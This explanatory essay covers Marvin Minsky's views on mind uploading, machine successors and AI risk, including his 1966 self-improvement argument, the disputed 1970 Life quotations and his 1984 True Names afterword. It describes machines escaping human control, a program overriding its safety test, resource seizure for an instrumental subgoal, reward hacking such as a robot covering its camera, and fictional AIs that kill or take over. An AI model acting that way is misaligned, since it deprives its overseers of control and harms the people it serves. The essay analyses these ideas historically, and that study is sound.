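# Marvin Minsky on mind uploading and machine successors

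## Who Minsky was and what he proposed

Marvin Minsky (9 August 1927 – 24 January 2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found the academic field of artificial intelligence. He spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he is best known for the laboratory he started there and for his theory that a mind consists of many simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. For several decades he also argued publicly that people should replace their bodies and brains with machinery, that intelligent machines would inherit the Earth, and that such machines might pursue goals their makers did not intend.

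### Career

Minsky grew up in New York City, served in the US Navy at the end of the Second World War and entered Harvard in 1946. There he read the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had shown in 1943 how one might build computer-like machines by wiring together idealised nerve cells. He wanted to make such a machine learn. In 1951, his first year as a graduate student at Princeton, he built a machine that *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (MIT News, 2016) calls the first neural network simulator. A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by links whose strengths change with experience.

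Minsky (1996), in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"*, recalled a machine with about four hundred vacuum tubes and forty magnetic clutches. The clutches turned adjustable resistors that each set the probability of a link passing a signal from one simulated nerve cell to another. The machine could imitate a rat learning its way through a maze, but it took longer to learn harder problems and never learned some of them. Making the network bigger sometimes made its performance worse. Minsky began to work "from the top down" instead, asking what rules of thumb a problem-solver needs and how it should represent knowledge.

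In August 1955, John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" for the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire (McCarthy et al., 1955). Minsky had met McCarthy, a mathematician, in graduate school. Historians usually date the field from the 1956 workshop.

Minsky joined the MIT faculty in 1958 and, according to MIT News, founded the AI laboratory with McCarthy a year later. Patrick Winston's biography *Marvin Minsky* puts the founding in the early 1960s. The dates most likely differ because a group existed well before a laboratory of that name did. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*, he directed an AI group inside a larger MIT computing project from 1968 to 1970, and the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1970 to 1972. McCarthy left around 1964 to start a second laboratory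 at Stanford. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied child development with Jean Piaget in Geneva, then ran the MIT group with Minsky for about a decade, until Winston, a former student of Minsky's, took over as director.

Minsky and McCarthy, who began the group, wanted different things from it. Minsky recalled in his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1983) that McCarthy looked for logical foundations for common-sense reasoning, while he himself pursued heuristics (rules of thumb that often work) and ideas about how brains might work. In the same piece he described AI as a science of the processes that can solve problems, and added that "it makes no difference that they be embodied in machines or minds". Much of what he later proposed about replacing brains depends on that premise, because if thinking is a matter of which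 processes run, the material that runs them can be changed.

In 1969 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Minsky the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his part in creating and promoting the field. That year he and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of a simple kind of learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert worked out which problems perceptrons could and could not solve. The simplest perceptron, for example, cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Winston credited the book with raising the standard of research on neural networks. Some critics blame it for driving people out of the subject in the 1970s, and Minsky complained that Rosenblatt's followers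 had mistaken a piece of mathematics for a political attack.

The quarrel is relevant mainly because it shows what sort of machine Minsky's predictions were about. He thought designers would have to combine many methods, including several kinds of network, and invent ways to manage them. He did not expect a single large network trained on a lot of data to become intelligent.

Minsky was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981–82, according to the Franklin Institute's *Marvin Minsky*. He published his theory of mind as *The Society of Mind* in 1986. By then he was a founding member of the MIT Media Lab, a new centre for research on computing, media and design. He held a chair in media arts and sciences there from 1990, and taught there until shortly before he died of a cerebral haemorrhage in Boston, aged 88.

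Minsky read science fiction from childhood, and as an adult he befriended many of its writers, including Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Vernor Vinge. He advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. Most novels bored him, but he considered science-fiction writers "our culture's most important original thinkers" because they tried to imagine what would happen if technologies, societies and minds were put together differently. His regard for the genre helps explain why he set out some of his most serious worries about AI in the afterword to a novella.

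### Four ideas he took up

**Mind uploading** means copying the functions of a particular brain into a machine so that the person's mind runs there. Researchers call the technical part of this whole brain emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of physical detail. Their example of a model that falls short is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would contain the trace of that memory or report that there was none.

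The usual plan for emulating a brain has three steps. Researchers record the activity of the living brain. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices under an electron microscope so that software can trace the nerve cells and their connections. Then they build a computer model that fits both sets of data and connect it to a real or simulated body. Uploading requires all of this and also assumes that the running copy would have the original person's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues set aside questions of consciousness and personality, but Minsky addressed them. He also described a more gradual route, in which people add devices to their brains and replace worn or limited parts until they have replaced everything.

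When Minsky took up the idea, nobody could even map a large brain. By 1994, the only nervous system anyone had mapped cell by cell was that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) granted that even if people knew how a brain worked, they could not yet copy a machine that complex if they had to build each component separately.

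Researchers have made progress since then, but a human brain is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that by 2025 researchers had completed several wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies, and the cost of reconstructing one nerve cell had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the about 86 billion nerve cells in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian cells are bigger and harder to trace. Recording was further behind, since no method could yet capture the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of the nerve cells in any animal at once.

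**Cryonics** is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Its supporters reason that the structures which hold memory and character may survive for a while after the heart stops, so future doctors might be able to save a patient whom present doctors cannot. Cold halts decay but does not repair damage, so revival depends on technology that does not exist at the time of freezing. Enthusiasts first froze a man for this purpose in 1967. When Minsky gave the practice his support, a few American organisations were storing bodies or heads, but none could revive anyone.

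**Molecular nanotechnology** is a proposed way of building things by placing atoms and molecules exactly where the design requires them. Ordinary manufacturing cuts, moulds or etches material in bulk, so two wires on a chip are never quite alike. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed using molecular machines instead. The central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that builds other things, including copies of itself. If assemblers worked, they could provide the means, which the other proposals lack, to repair frozen tissue and to make a replacement brain with as many parts as the original. When Minsky began to encourage Drexler at MIT in the late 1970s, the technology existed only as argument and calculation. Physicists at IBM first moved a single atom to a chosen spot in 1989. Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, remembered Minsky as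 an adviser from the institute's earliest days.

**Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to pass beyond the limits of human biology. Unlike the other three, it is an opinion about what people ought to do, so someone could hold it while doubting that any particular technology will work. The biologist Julian Huxley gave the word its modern sense in 1957, but the view had hardly any organised following before the late 1980s. By then, Minsky had been speculating about intelligent machines and their consequences for about twenty years. He later joined the council of advisers of the Extropy Institute, one of the first transhumanist organisations.

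### Three claims to keep apart

Minsky drew on all of these ideas, and what he said about them comes down to three claims:

- People can become machines.
- Machines will succeed people as the leading minds on Earth.
- Machines may pursue goals that we did not intend.

The claim that people can become machines depends on an engineering claim, that someone will eventually build working substitutes for every part of the body and brain, and on a claim about identity, that the person would still be there afterwards. Minsky thought that you would not survive having your brain swapped for somebody else's, because you would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". By that reasoning, a substitute that kept the knowledge and the processes would preserve you. A reader could accept the engineering claim and still reject this, for instance by holding that a perfect copy of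 a person is a second person. Minsky also wanted people to become machines, because he thought human lives were too short and human brains too slow.

The prediction of machine successors does not depend on uploading, because programmers might build minds superior to ours without copying a brain. Minsky was sure that machines would one day rival human intelligence, but he would not fix a date. MIT News quoted him as saying that the timing would depend on how many people were working on the right problems. He took the name "mind-children" for machine successors from the roboticist Hans Moravec, along with the attitude that they would be humanity's offspring. On that view, people need not think of the succession as a defeat. Evidence about how fast AI is advancing can settle whether the forecast is right, but not whether this value judgement is.

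Minsky's separate warning about unintended goals concerns what can go wrong when people give a machine a task and let it choose the means. In the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) thought that the danger grew with the range of methods left open, and that it was greatest with programs designed to make themselves more powerful. With such programs, he wrote, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours. He later illustrated the worry with the Riemann hypothesis example, a thought experiment in which a machine seizes vast resources to settle one mathematical problem. Getting more computers is an instrumental subgoal for that machine, meaning something it seeks only because it helps with another goal. The machine could do great harm without being given a malicious purpose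 or being anyone's successor.

None of these claims entails another, and two of them are in tension. Calling machine successors our children is comforting only if they carry on something we care about, and a machine that took over through an error in its design might not. But parents do not choose all of their children's goals either, and someone who takes the comparison seriously may be willing to accept successors with goals their makers did not have.

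Minsky held all three claims but emphasized different ones at different times. In 1984, writing about a story in which a program seems to have ambitious motives of its own, he focused on goals and how they go wrong. Ten years later, he wrote for the general readers of *Scientific American* about replacing brains and about the robots that would be our heirs. His closest remark there to a warning about machines was that we must take care with things "(such as ourselves)" that might be able to reproduce.

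## Early warnings in magazines, 1966 and 1970

Minsky had raised the question of machines escaping human control well before either of those pieces. In September 1966 *Scientific American* published his article "Artificial Intelligence". Four years later a journalist quoted him at length in a *Life* story about a robot. Minsky disowned that report, though people still quote it as his.

### The argument of 1966

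Much of the 1966 article describes programs that already existed. Thomas Evans had written one that answered geometric analogy questions of the kind found in intelligence tests. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in simple English, Lawrence Roberts's worked out the shapes of solid objects from a photograph, and Arthur Samuel's learned to play draughts. At the end of the article, Minsky asked what would happen if a program could work on itself. The magazine reprinted that passage, with a cut, fifty years later as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. The argument goes roughly like this:

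1. To improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one.
2. Nothing about machines rules this out. If a program has a model of its own workings, self-improvement is one more problem for it to solve.
3. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.
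4. Once people write programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", in which the machine improves both itself and its model of itself.
5. People may or may not be able to keep some control of the machines. Either way, the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would completely change what people do and hope for.

Samuel's draughts program improved itself only in a narrow sense, far short of what Minsky had in mind. It scored board positions with a formula and adjusted the formula's weights with experience, but it had no description of its own method of searching through moves and could not have devised a better one. Its improvement was also easy to measure, since a better player wins more games. A program that has to deal with any problem has no such simple score, and Minsky did not explain in this passage how it would tell a better version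 of itself from a worse one.

The step from self-improvement to rapid evolution is the weakest in Minsky's argument. It assumes that finding one improvement makes the next easier to find, or at least not much harder. Suppose a program makes itself 10 per cent better, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the size of the last. Even if it continued forever, it would never be more than about 21 per cent better than when it started. Minsky gave no reason to expect faster progress than this. He also knew from his early work on learning networks that making a system bigger could make it worse.

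He did not give a date either, writing that it was hard to say how close the threshold was. But his remark that existing programs were "not quite smart enough" suggests he did not think it was very far away.

When Minsky discussed keeping control of machines, he added "assuming that we would want to". He left open whether we should want to keep control, which most people who worry about losing it take for granted. He may have meant only that people might willingly hand over control because the machines would do a better job, or he may have meant that superior minds would have some claim to run their own affairs. The passage is ambiguous, though his later description of robots as our children makes the second reading plausible. "Veiled" is a fair word for the warning, since Minsky didn't say the change would be bad or recommend doing anything about it.

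### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good had published a similar argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge later quoted the argument at length in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

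Good's version is tighter because the machine's ability to design better machines follows from his definition. Minsky started with a program that had a rudimentary understanding of itself and might be much less intelligent than a person. If he was right, the process could begin before anyone had built a machine with human-level intelligence. But he then needed improvements to keep coming all the way up from that low starting point, while Good needed them only from above human level.

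Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he treated control of the machine as a condition for getting its benefits. Minsky took neither position in the 1966 passage.

Good was also more willing to give dates. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, traced how Good's forecasts changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years). In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

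### What *Life* printed

Shakey was a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a rangefinder on top, and it took its instructions by radio from a separate computer. Brad Darrach wrote about it in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, which *Life* published on 20 November 1970. He had also spoken to people at Project MAC, the MIT computing project to which Minsky's group belonged. In the article, Minsky says that:

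- In three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.
- He was afraid that the spiral of computers designing better computers "could get out of control".
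- Switching off a computer that defended a country or ran its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. The Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and would then have the United States at their mercy.
- Once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."
- He had warned the Pentagon "again and again" that the field was getting into dangerous country, and the people there did not seem to understand.

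Darrach also argued that safeguards could fail, though it is unclear how much of this argument came from Minsky. People could program a supercomputer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could write one that overrides the test. It might do this without malice if it rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. According to Darrach, Minsky and Seymour Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems that society needs to survive.

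The spiral is essentially the 1966 argument, extended to computers that design and build hardware. The new parts are the date, the point that dependence and international rivalry would make it hard to switch the machines off, and a recommendation about what to do first.

### Did he say it?

Minsky said he did not make the three-to-eight-year forecast. Muehlhauser gathered the evidence, mostly from histories of AI. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and put out a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, described a long rebuttal in which he denied "quotations", in the plural, so he may have disowned the remark about pets as well. It is hard to be sure because the rebuttal seems to be missing, and Muehlhauser was still asking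 for a copy in 2016.

The people who built Shakey complained too. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems at the time. Peter Hart, another member of the team, also recalled the change in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), *Shakey*, saying that they moved to a new machine in 1970 and rewrote much of the software around then. Hart said Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

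Several of the article's easily checked details are wrong. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He thought that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier wrote that it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also described it moving at about four miles an hour, fast enough to cover a kilometre in under ten minutes. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher who followed the project, estimated that Shakey probably never travelled a kilometre in its working life.

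But Darrach did not invent everything. Shakey did use the baseboards to work out where it was. In the article's opening scene, the robot pushes a ramp up to a platform, rolls up the ramp and pushes a block off the platform. The robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, on its page *1967*, has photographs of Shakey doing this on 7 October 1969, more than a year before the story came out. If Raphael was right that Darrach saw no demonstration, Darrach probably watched a film or heard about the experiment, and wrote as if he had been in the room.

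The quotations may well be a similar mixture. Those about the spiral and about losing control are close to what Minsky had published in 1966, so he probably did say something of the kind. The three-to-eight-year forecast has no such support, and Minsky denied it when the article appeared, before it had had time to fail, so he was not just trying to get out of an embarrassing mistake. The remark about pets sounds like a joke he might have made, but Darrach is the only early source for it.

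The denial has had little effect on how people use the article. American Heritage (2001) credited Minsky with saying in the late 1960s that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", which adds a deadline and drops the hope that we might be lucky enough to be kept. In 2022 the business professor Gary Smith, writing for Mind Matters, a site that covers artificial intelligence, still attributed the three-to-eight-year forecast to Minsky.

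### The forecasts he did make

Minsky's published forecasts were less dramatic, but they were also too optimistic. Muehlhauser found two from the 1960s. In 1961, aged 33, Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In a 1967 book he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the period of the second forecast ended between 1992 and 1997, when nobody had a machine that came close. In the first, Minsky wrote only that machines "may" surpass us, but they had not done so by the time he died in 2016.

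These forecasts also cast some doubt on how Minsky remembered his views. In the 1997 interview he said he had believed in "realism" about AI, and cited John McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using that line before 1981. Someone who gives that range is not convinced that the problem will be substantially solved within a generation. The *Life* forecast is probably not his, but he was more confident in the 1960s than he later remembered.

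Minsky's evidence was mostly separate successes like those in the 1966 article, where a program did one fairly difficult thing well. The work described in detail in Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) is on computer vision, an ability that people have without trying. Darrach reported that in the autumn of 1970 Minsky and Papert began a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. If that is accurate, the MIT group knew very well how far its programs were from the forecast machine, which was supposed to be reading Shakespeare by 1978 at the latest.

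Minsky's optimism depended on these separate successes adding up to general intelligence, but they did not. He recalled in *Smart Machines* that theoretical progress had begun to slow by the late 1970s, even as useful applications spread. The main problem was that each system worked for only one specialised purpose. American Heritage reported that by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

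Muehlhauser gives several examples of other people who doubted the optimists from the start. On a 1961 panel, Minsky said it was still possible that the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He also bet that it could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who had helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem for the distant future, if it ever became one. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in his report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser read it half a century later and thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the approaches of the time.

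In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field were asked when computing systems would reach adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. Minsky's 1967 forecast was towards the optimistic end of this range, but many respondents were similarly optimistic.

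### Warning or boast?

Minsky was probably both boasting and warning. In 1970 the Pentagon was paying for most AI research, and a researcher who tells his funders that his machines may soon be too intelligent to control is also telling them that the work is going well. The remarks in *Life* about genius-level machines and incalculable powers sound like a boast of this kind, if he made them. But boasting does not explain the reported advice to solve the problem of control before relying on the machines. If Minsky pressed this on Pentagon officials, he was warning people who could have acted on it, and who could also have cut his funding. Darrach is the only source for those conversations.

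The missed dates are evidence that Minsky misjudged how fast the field was moving, and critics have cited them as such. They do not refute his 1966 argument, because it only concerns what would follow if somebody wrote a program that could substantially improve itself. In 1984 he returned to such programs and described more specifically how they might go wrong.

For someone giving a warning, Minsky sounds oddly calm about machines displacing people. Darrach asked him whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. "And why not?" Minsky replied, adding that the brain was just a computer "made out of meat". Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, took a similar view, telling Darrach that if people and machines came into conflict, "my loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". These quotations are no more reliable than the others in the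 article, but Minsky's fits with the doubt he had published four years earlier about whether people would want to stay in control.

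## The 1984 afterword to "True Names"

*True Names* (Vinge, 1981) is about Roger Pollack, a novelist who breaks into computers under the name Mr. Slippery. Government agents find out who he is and force him to spy on the Mailman, a mysterious figure who takes a day or two to answer messages and is quietly rewriting the programs that run the federal government. The Mailman turns out to be a machine, and after its defeat an ageing hacker called Erythrina starts building a second, larger version of herself inside the network.

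Minsky probably came to write the afterword through a conference. Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, told Wired (2012) that he had been at an AI conference in 1982 with Minsky and a panel of science-fiction writers. He first used the word "singularity" there, for the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and we can no longer understand the future. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said the meeting was the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Minsky was the association's president in 1981–82. In 1983 James Frenkel, editor of the series in which the novella first appeared, founded Bluejay Books, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Frenkel, James R*. Bluejay reissued the story in November 1984 with an essay that Minsky had written "especially for this book". The note about him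 called him the director of MIT's AI laboratory, a job he had given up in the early 1970s.

### The different texts

The afterword exists in several versions, including the Bluejay printing and a file headed "'Society of Mind' version", which Minsky dated 1 October 1984. The file leaves out most of the references to Vinge's plot and repeats some paragraphs in slightly different words. Minsky was probably adapting the afterword for his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*.

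Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, dates the original afterword to 1983, as did Kirkus Reviews when a 2001 anthology reprinted it. Minsky may have started it that early. But the Bluejay text describes the Macintosh as having already brought icons into the mainstream, and Apple only launched the Macintosh in January 1984.

The wording varies too. In the Bluejay edition, Minsky blames "we greedy, lazy, master-minds" for the worst of the risks, while Muehlhauser quotes "our greedy, lazy, masterminds", which could refer to other people. MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography* also lists a web copy, which Muehlhauser describes as slightly modified.

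More importantly, Minsky changed the order of the argument. In the book, he discussed self-deception first and then the danger of letting a servant choose the means. In the October version, he put the servant first, which is easier to follow because a servant can misread even a clear wish, while self-deception is a reason to doubt that people have clear wishes.

### Stating wishes and delegating the means

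Minsky began with how people use things they do not understand. In his example, an architect invents a way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door. If it has a knob or an EXIT sign on it, every visitor will know what to do. An icon represents what a thing is for and leaves out how it works.

"Surely the days of programming, as we know it, are numbered," Minsky wrote in the Bluejay text. Programmers in 1984 had to spell out a procedure step by step. He predicted that people would instead express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. This has largely come true, but he expected people to build their own knowledge of programming into these tools "once and for all", whereas today's language models learned it from a huge number of examples.

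In the October version, Minsky wrote that the more methods we leave open to our servants, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that we may not realise they have misread our goals "until it is too late to turn back". He said this was true whether or not we program the servants, so it applies to human servants too.

Minsky didn't explain why a wider choice of methods should be more dangerous, and it isn't always. Suppose one possible method in a hundred does serious harm. A servant who picks a method at random will do harm 1 per cent of the time, however many methods are available. But if the servant picks the fastest method, and the harmful ones are fastest because they skip precautions, the servant will do harm whenever at least one of them is available. The chance of this is about 10 per cent with ten methods (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and over 99 per cent with five hundred. On this account,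 a wide choice is dangerous when the servant is good at searching through it, as a very capable program would be.

Both 1984 texts illustrate the point with three old stories about wishes:

- In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem by Goethe, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and does not know the spell to stop it. He chops it in half and then has two brooms fetching water.
- In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after machinery kills his son at work.
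- In the Faust legend, a scholar acquires a very able servant, the devil Mephistopheles, who is after his soul.

Minsky described these stories as cases where the servant misinterprets the goal, "perhaps even maliciously", but they go wrong in different ways. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the broom does exactly what the apprentice ordered, but he didn't tell it when to stop. In "The Monkey's Paw", the man making the wish doesn't specify what he is unwilling to lose. A more careful order might have saved either of them, but probably not Faust, whose servant understands what he wants but has different aims.

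### Self-deception

People struggling to write a program or an essay often tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Minsky thought they were deceiving themselves by assuming that the mind contains a simple inner self with, in the Bluejay wording, "pure and unmixed wishes, intentions, and goals". If it did, people could make their intentions clear just by improving that self's connection to the outside world. But "we simply aren't made that way", he wrote in both 1984 texts. In the modified wording that circulates online, he followed this with "Our goals themselves are ambiguous."

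His reasons are in the rest of the essay, which summarises the theory he was about to publish as *The Society of Mind*. He suspected that the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, which evolved at different times and represent things in different ways. He compared consciousness to a user at a terminal who picks names from a menu without seeing the machinery. As an example, he suggested watching yourself turn a corner. You tip your body towards the inside of the turn, start to fall, and catch yourself on the next step, but you are aware only of wanting to go that way.

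If that is right, a stated wish is one part of the mind's report of what the whole person wants, and that part has little access to the others, which may want something else. A smoker might tell a household robot to lock up the cigarettes, then order it at midnight to hand one over. Both orders are clear, so even with a better interface that conveyed them accurately, the robot would still have to decide which one to obey.

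I think the theory gives less support to this conclusion than Minsky suggested.

A mind can have many parts without having conflicting wishes, just as a firm with a hundred departments can have one plan. Minsky himself wrote that a mind needs some kind of administration whose higher levels deal with goals and plans, and that conscious terms are mainly for expressing these. So conscious reports ought to be more accurate about what we want than about how we do things. Most of his examples, such as walking and balancing on a bicycle, are about how we do things. To show that people are also ignorant of what they want, he relied mainly on the observation, true but much older than his theory of the mind, that they often act on motives they don't suspect.

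### The ultimate risk

Minsky saw "the ultimate risk" in people writing goal-achieving programs that make themselves increasingly powerful through learning and "self-evolution". In 1966 he had predicted that such programs would improve rapidly. In 1984 he added that people would build them not only for the power but also to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. If a genie offered you three wishes, he asked, wouldn't your first be "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!"

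The joke connects self-improving programs with self-deception. People who can't work out what they want will be tempted to ask the machine. If they do, they will be letting it choose their goals as well as how to reach them. They would also have trouble checking its answer, since they didn't know what they wanted in the first place.

Others have treated the genie's task as a possible solution. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, quotes a 1982 suggestion by I. J. Good. Good wondered whether people had to solve the problems of philosophy before designing an ethical machine, and thought they might build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them. This would work only if the machine were safe while it worked on them.

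Minsky thought that a very small mistake in the design of machines this powerful could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. He didn't say why a small mistake would be enough. Perhaps he reasoned that people can usually find and fix a fault in an ordinary program, but a program that keeps getting more powerful may soon be able to stop them. That reasoning also assumes that the program won't fix the fault itself as it becomes more intelligent. It might not, because understanding what its designers wanted wouldn't necessarily give it a reason to do what they wanted.

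### Four fictional machines

Minsky took his examples of machines with the wrong priorities from science fiction:

- **The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947)** have a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere with everything people do and lobotomise those who resist. In the Bluejay text Minsky called their purpose "well-meaning", and in October "allegedly benevolent". Wikipedia's *With Folded Hands* quotes Williamson's worry that technology developed "with the best intentions" might turn out disastrously.
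- **Colossus, in the 1966 novel by D. F. Jones** (Minsky got the initials wrong), is a defence computer built during an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It takes control of the planet. Minsky wrote that its purpose was to protect us from "an unsuspected enemy", which is an odd description of the first novel. He was probably thinking of the Martians in the sequels.
- **HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey***, kills most of the crew. In the Bluejay text, HAL "considers us inadequate to the mission we ourselves have proposed". In October, Minsky wrote that HAL decides we cannot properly appreciate the mission. Arthur C. Clarke's novel gives another cause, which is that HAL had orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew and could not reconcile this with being truthful.
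- **The Mailman** differs from the others in that Minsky did not trace its behaviour to any purpose people had given it. In both texts it simply has motives "of its very own".

Williamson's robots are the most useful of these examples because they pose a problem for an obvious remedy. In 1959, Good wrote that the important thing would be to give intelligent machines "the aim of serving human beings". The robots sincerely pursue that aim, but it is hard to say what counts as serving someone, and according to Minsky's account of self-deception, the people being served may not know either.

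### Wrong instructions and wrong lessons

Researchers now distinguish between designers specifying a goal wrongly and a system learning the wrong goal. Suppose designers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, and it learns to cover the camera. They specified the goal wrongly, since the robot is doing what they rewarded. Now suppose they train a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward is correct, but the program may learn to run to the right instead, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. A better reward would fix the robot's problem but not the program's, since the program's reward was already correct.

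Minsky's warning about servants is mostly about wrong specification. So is "With Folded Hands", in which robots faithfully follow a bad directive. The Mailman is closer to a system that has acquired its own goal, and an "accident of careless design" could cover either failure. Minsky also expected the dangerous programs to learn and change themselves, which could give them goals that nobody wrote down. But he did not say that learning could alter a program's goals, so it would be too generous to credit him with the modern distinction between wrongly specified and acquired goals.

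Self-deception doesn't fit either category well. A designer could write down a person's stated goal exactly, and the system could learn exactly that goal, but the result could still be bad because the person was wrong about what they wanted. Calling this another case of wrong specification suggests that the designer missed a correct one, and Minsky doubted that a correct one exists.

### What he left out

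Minsky offered no remedy, such as testing these programs, limiting what they could do, keeping a way to switch them off, or ceasing to build them. Good had at least considered the off switch in 1970, when he pointed out that a machine could recommend operators who would not mind losing their jobs and then replace them with robots.

Minsky came closest to giving advice when he called it risky for people to avoid "understanding how our wishes will be realized". This suggests that people should keep checking how their programs carry out those wishes. But a few paragraphs earlier, he had looked forward to programmers no longer having "the need to understand all the smaller details" of how code works. He did not say which details people could safely ignore.

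He also gave no probabilities or dates, and did not describe how a machine with a harmless goal might come to need things that people need. He did have some of the ideas for that argument. In a speech to the 1985 Personal Computer Forum, which reused much of the afterword, he said, "What happens if you have a goal? You make subgoals." *MarvinMinskySpeaks* (^z, 2024) quotes this from a transcript. Minsky was talking about human minds, and he applied the idea to a machine seizing resources in his later Riemann hypothesis example.

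The warnings take up only three paragraphs of a long essay. Right after them in the Bluejay text, Minsky asked whether a simulated Erythrina would be a genuine extension of the original or just a new being that resembled her. He concluded that life inside a machine "could be very much the same" as ordinary life, because we are already processes running in the machinery of our brains. This conclusion is about what such a life would be like and leaves open whether the simulation would be Erythrina.

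Minsky did not think the size of the brain was a serious obstacle either. A million bits of computer memory cost a million dollars in 1960 and about a hundred dollars in 1984. He thought the only thing missing was most of the knowledge needed to make machines intelligent.

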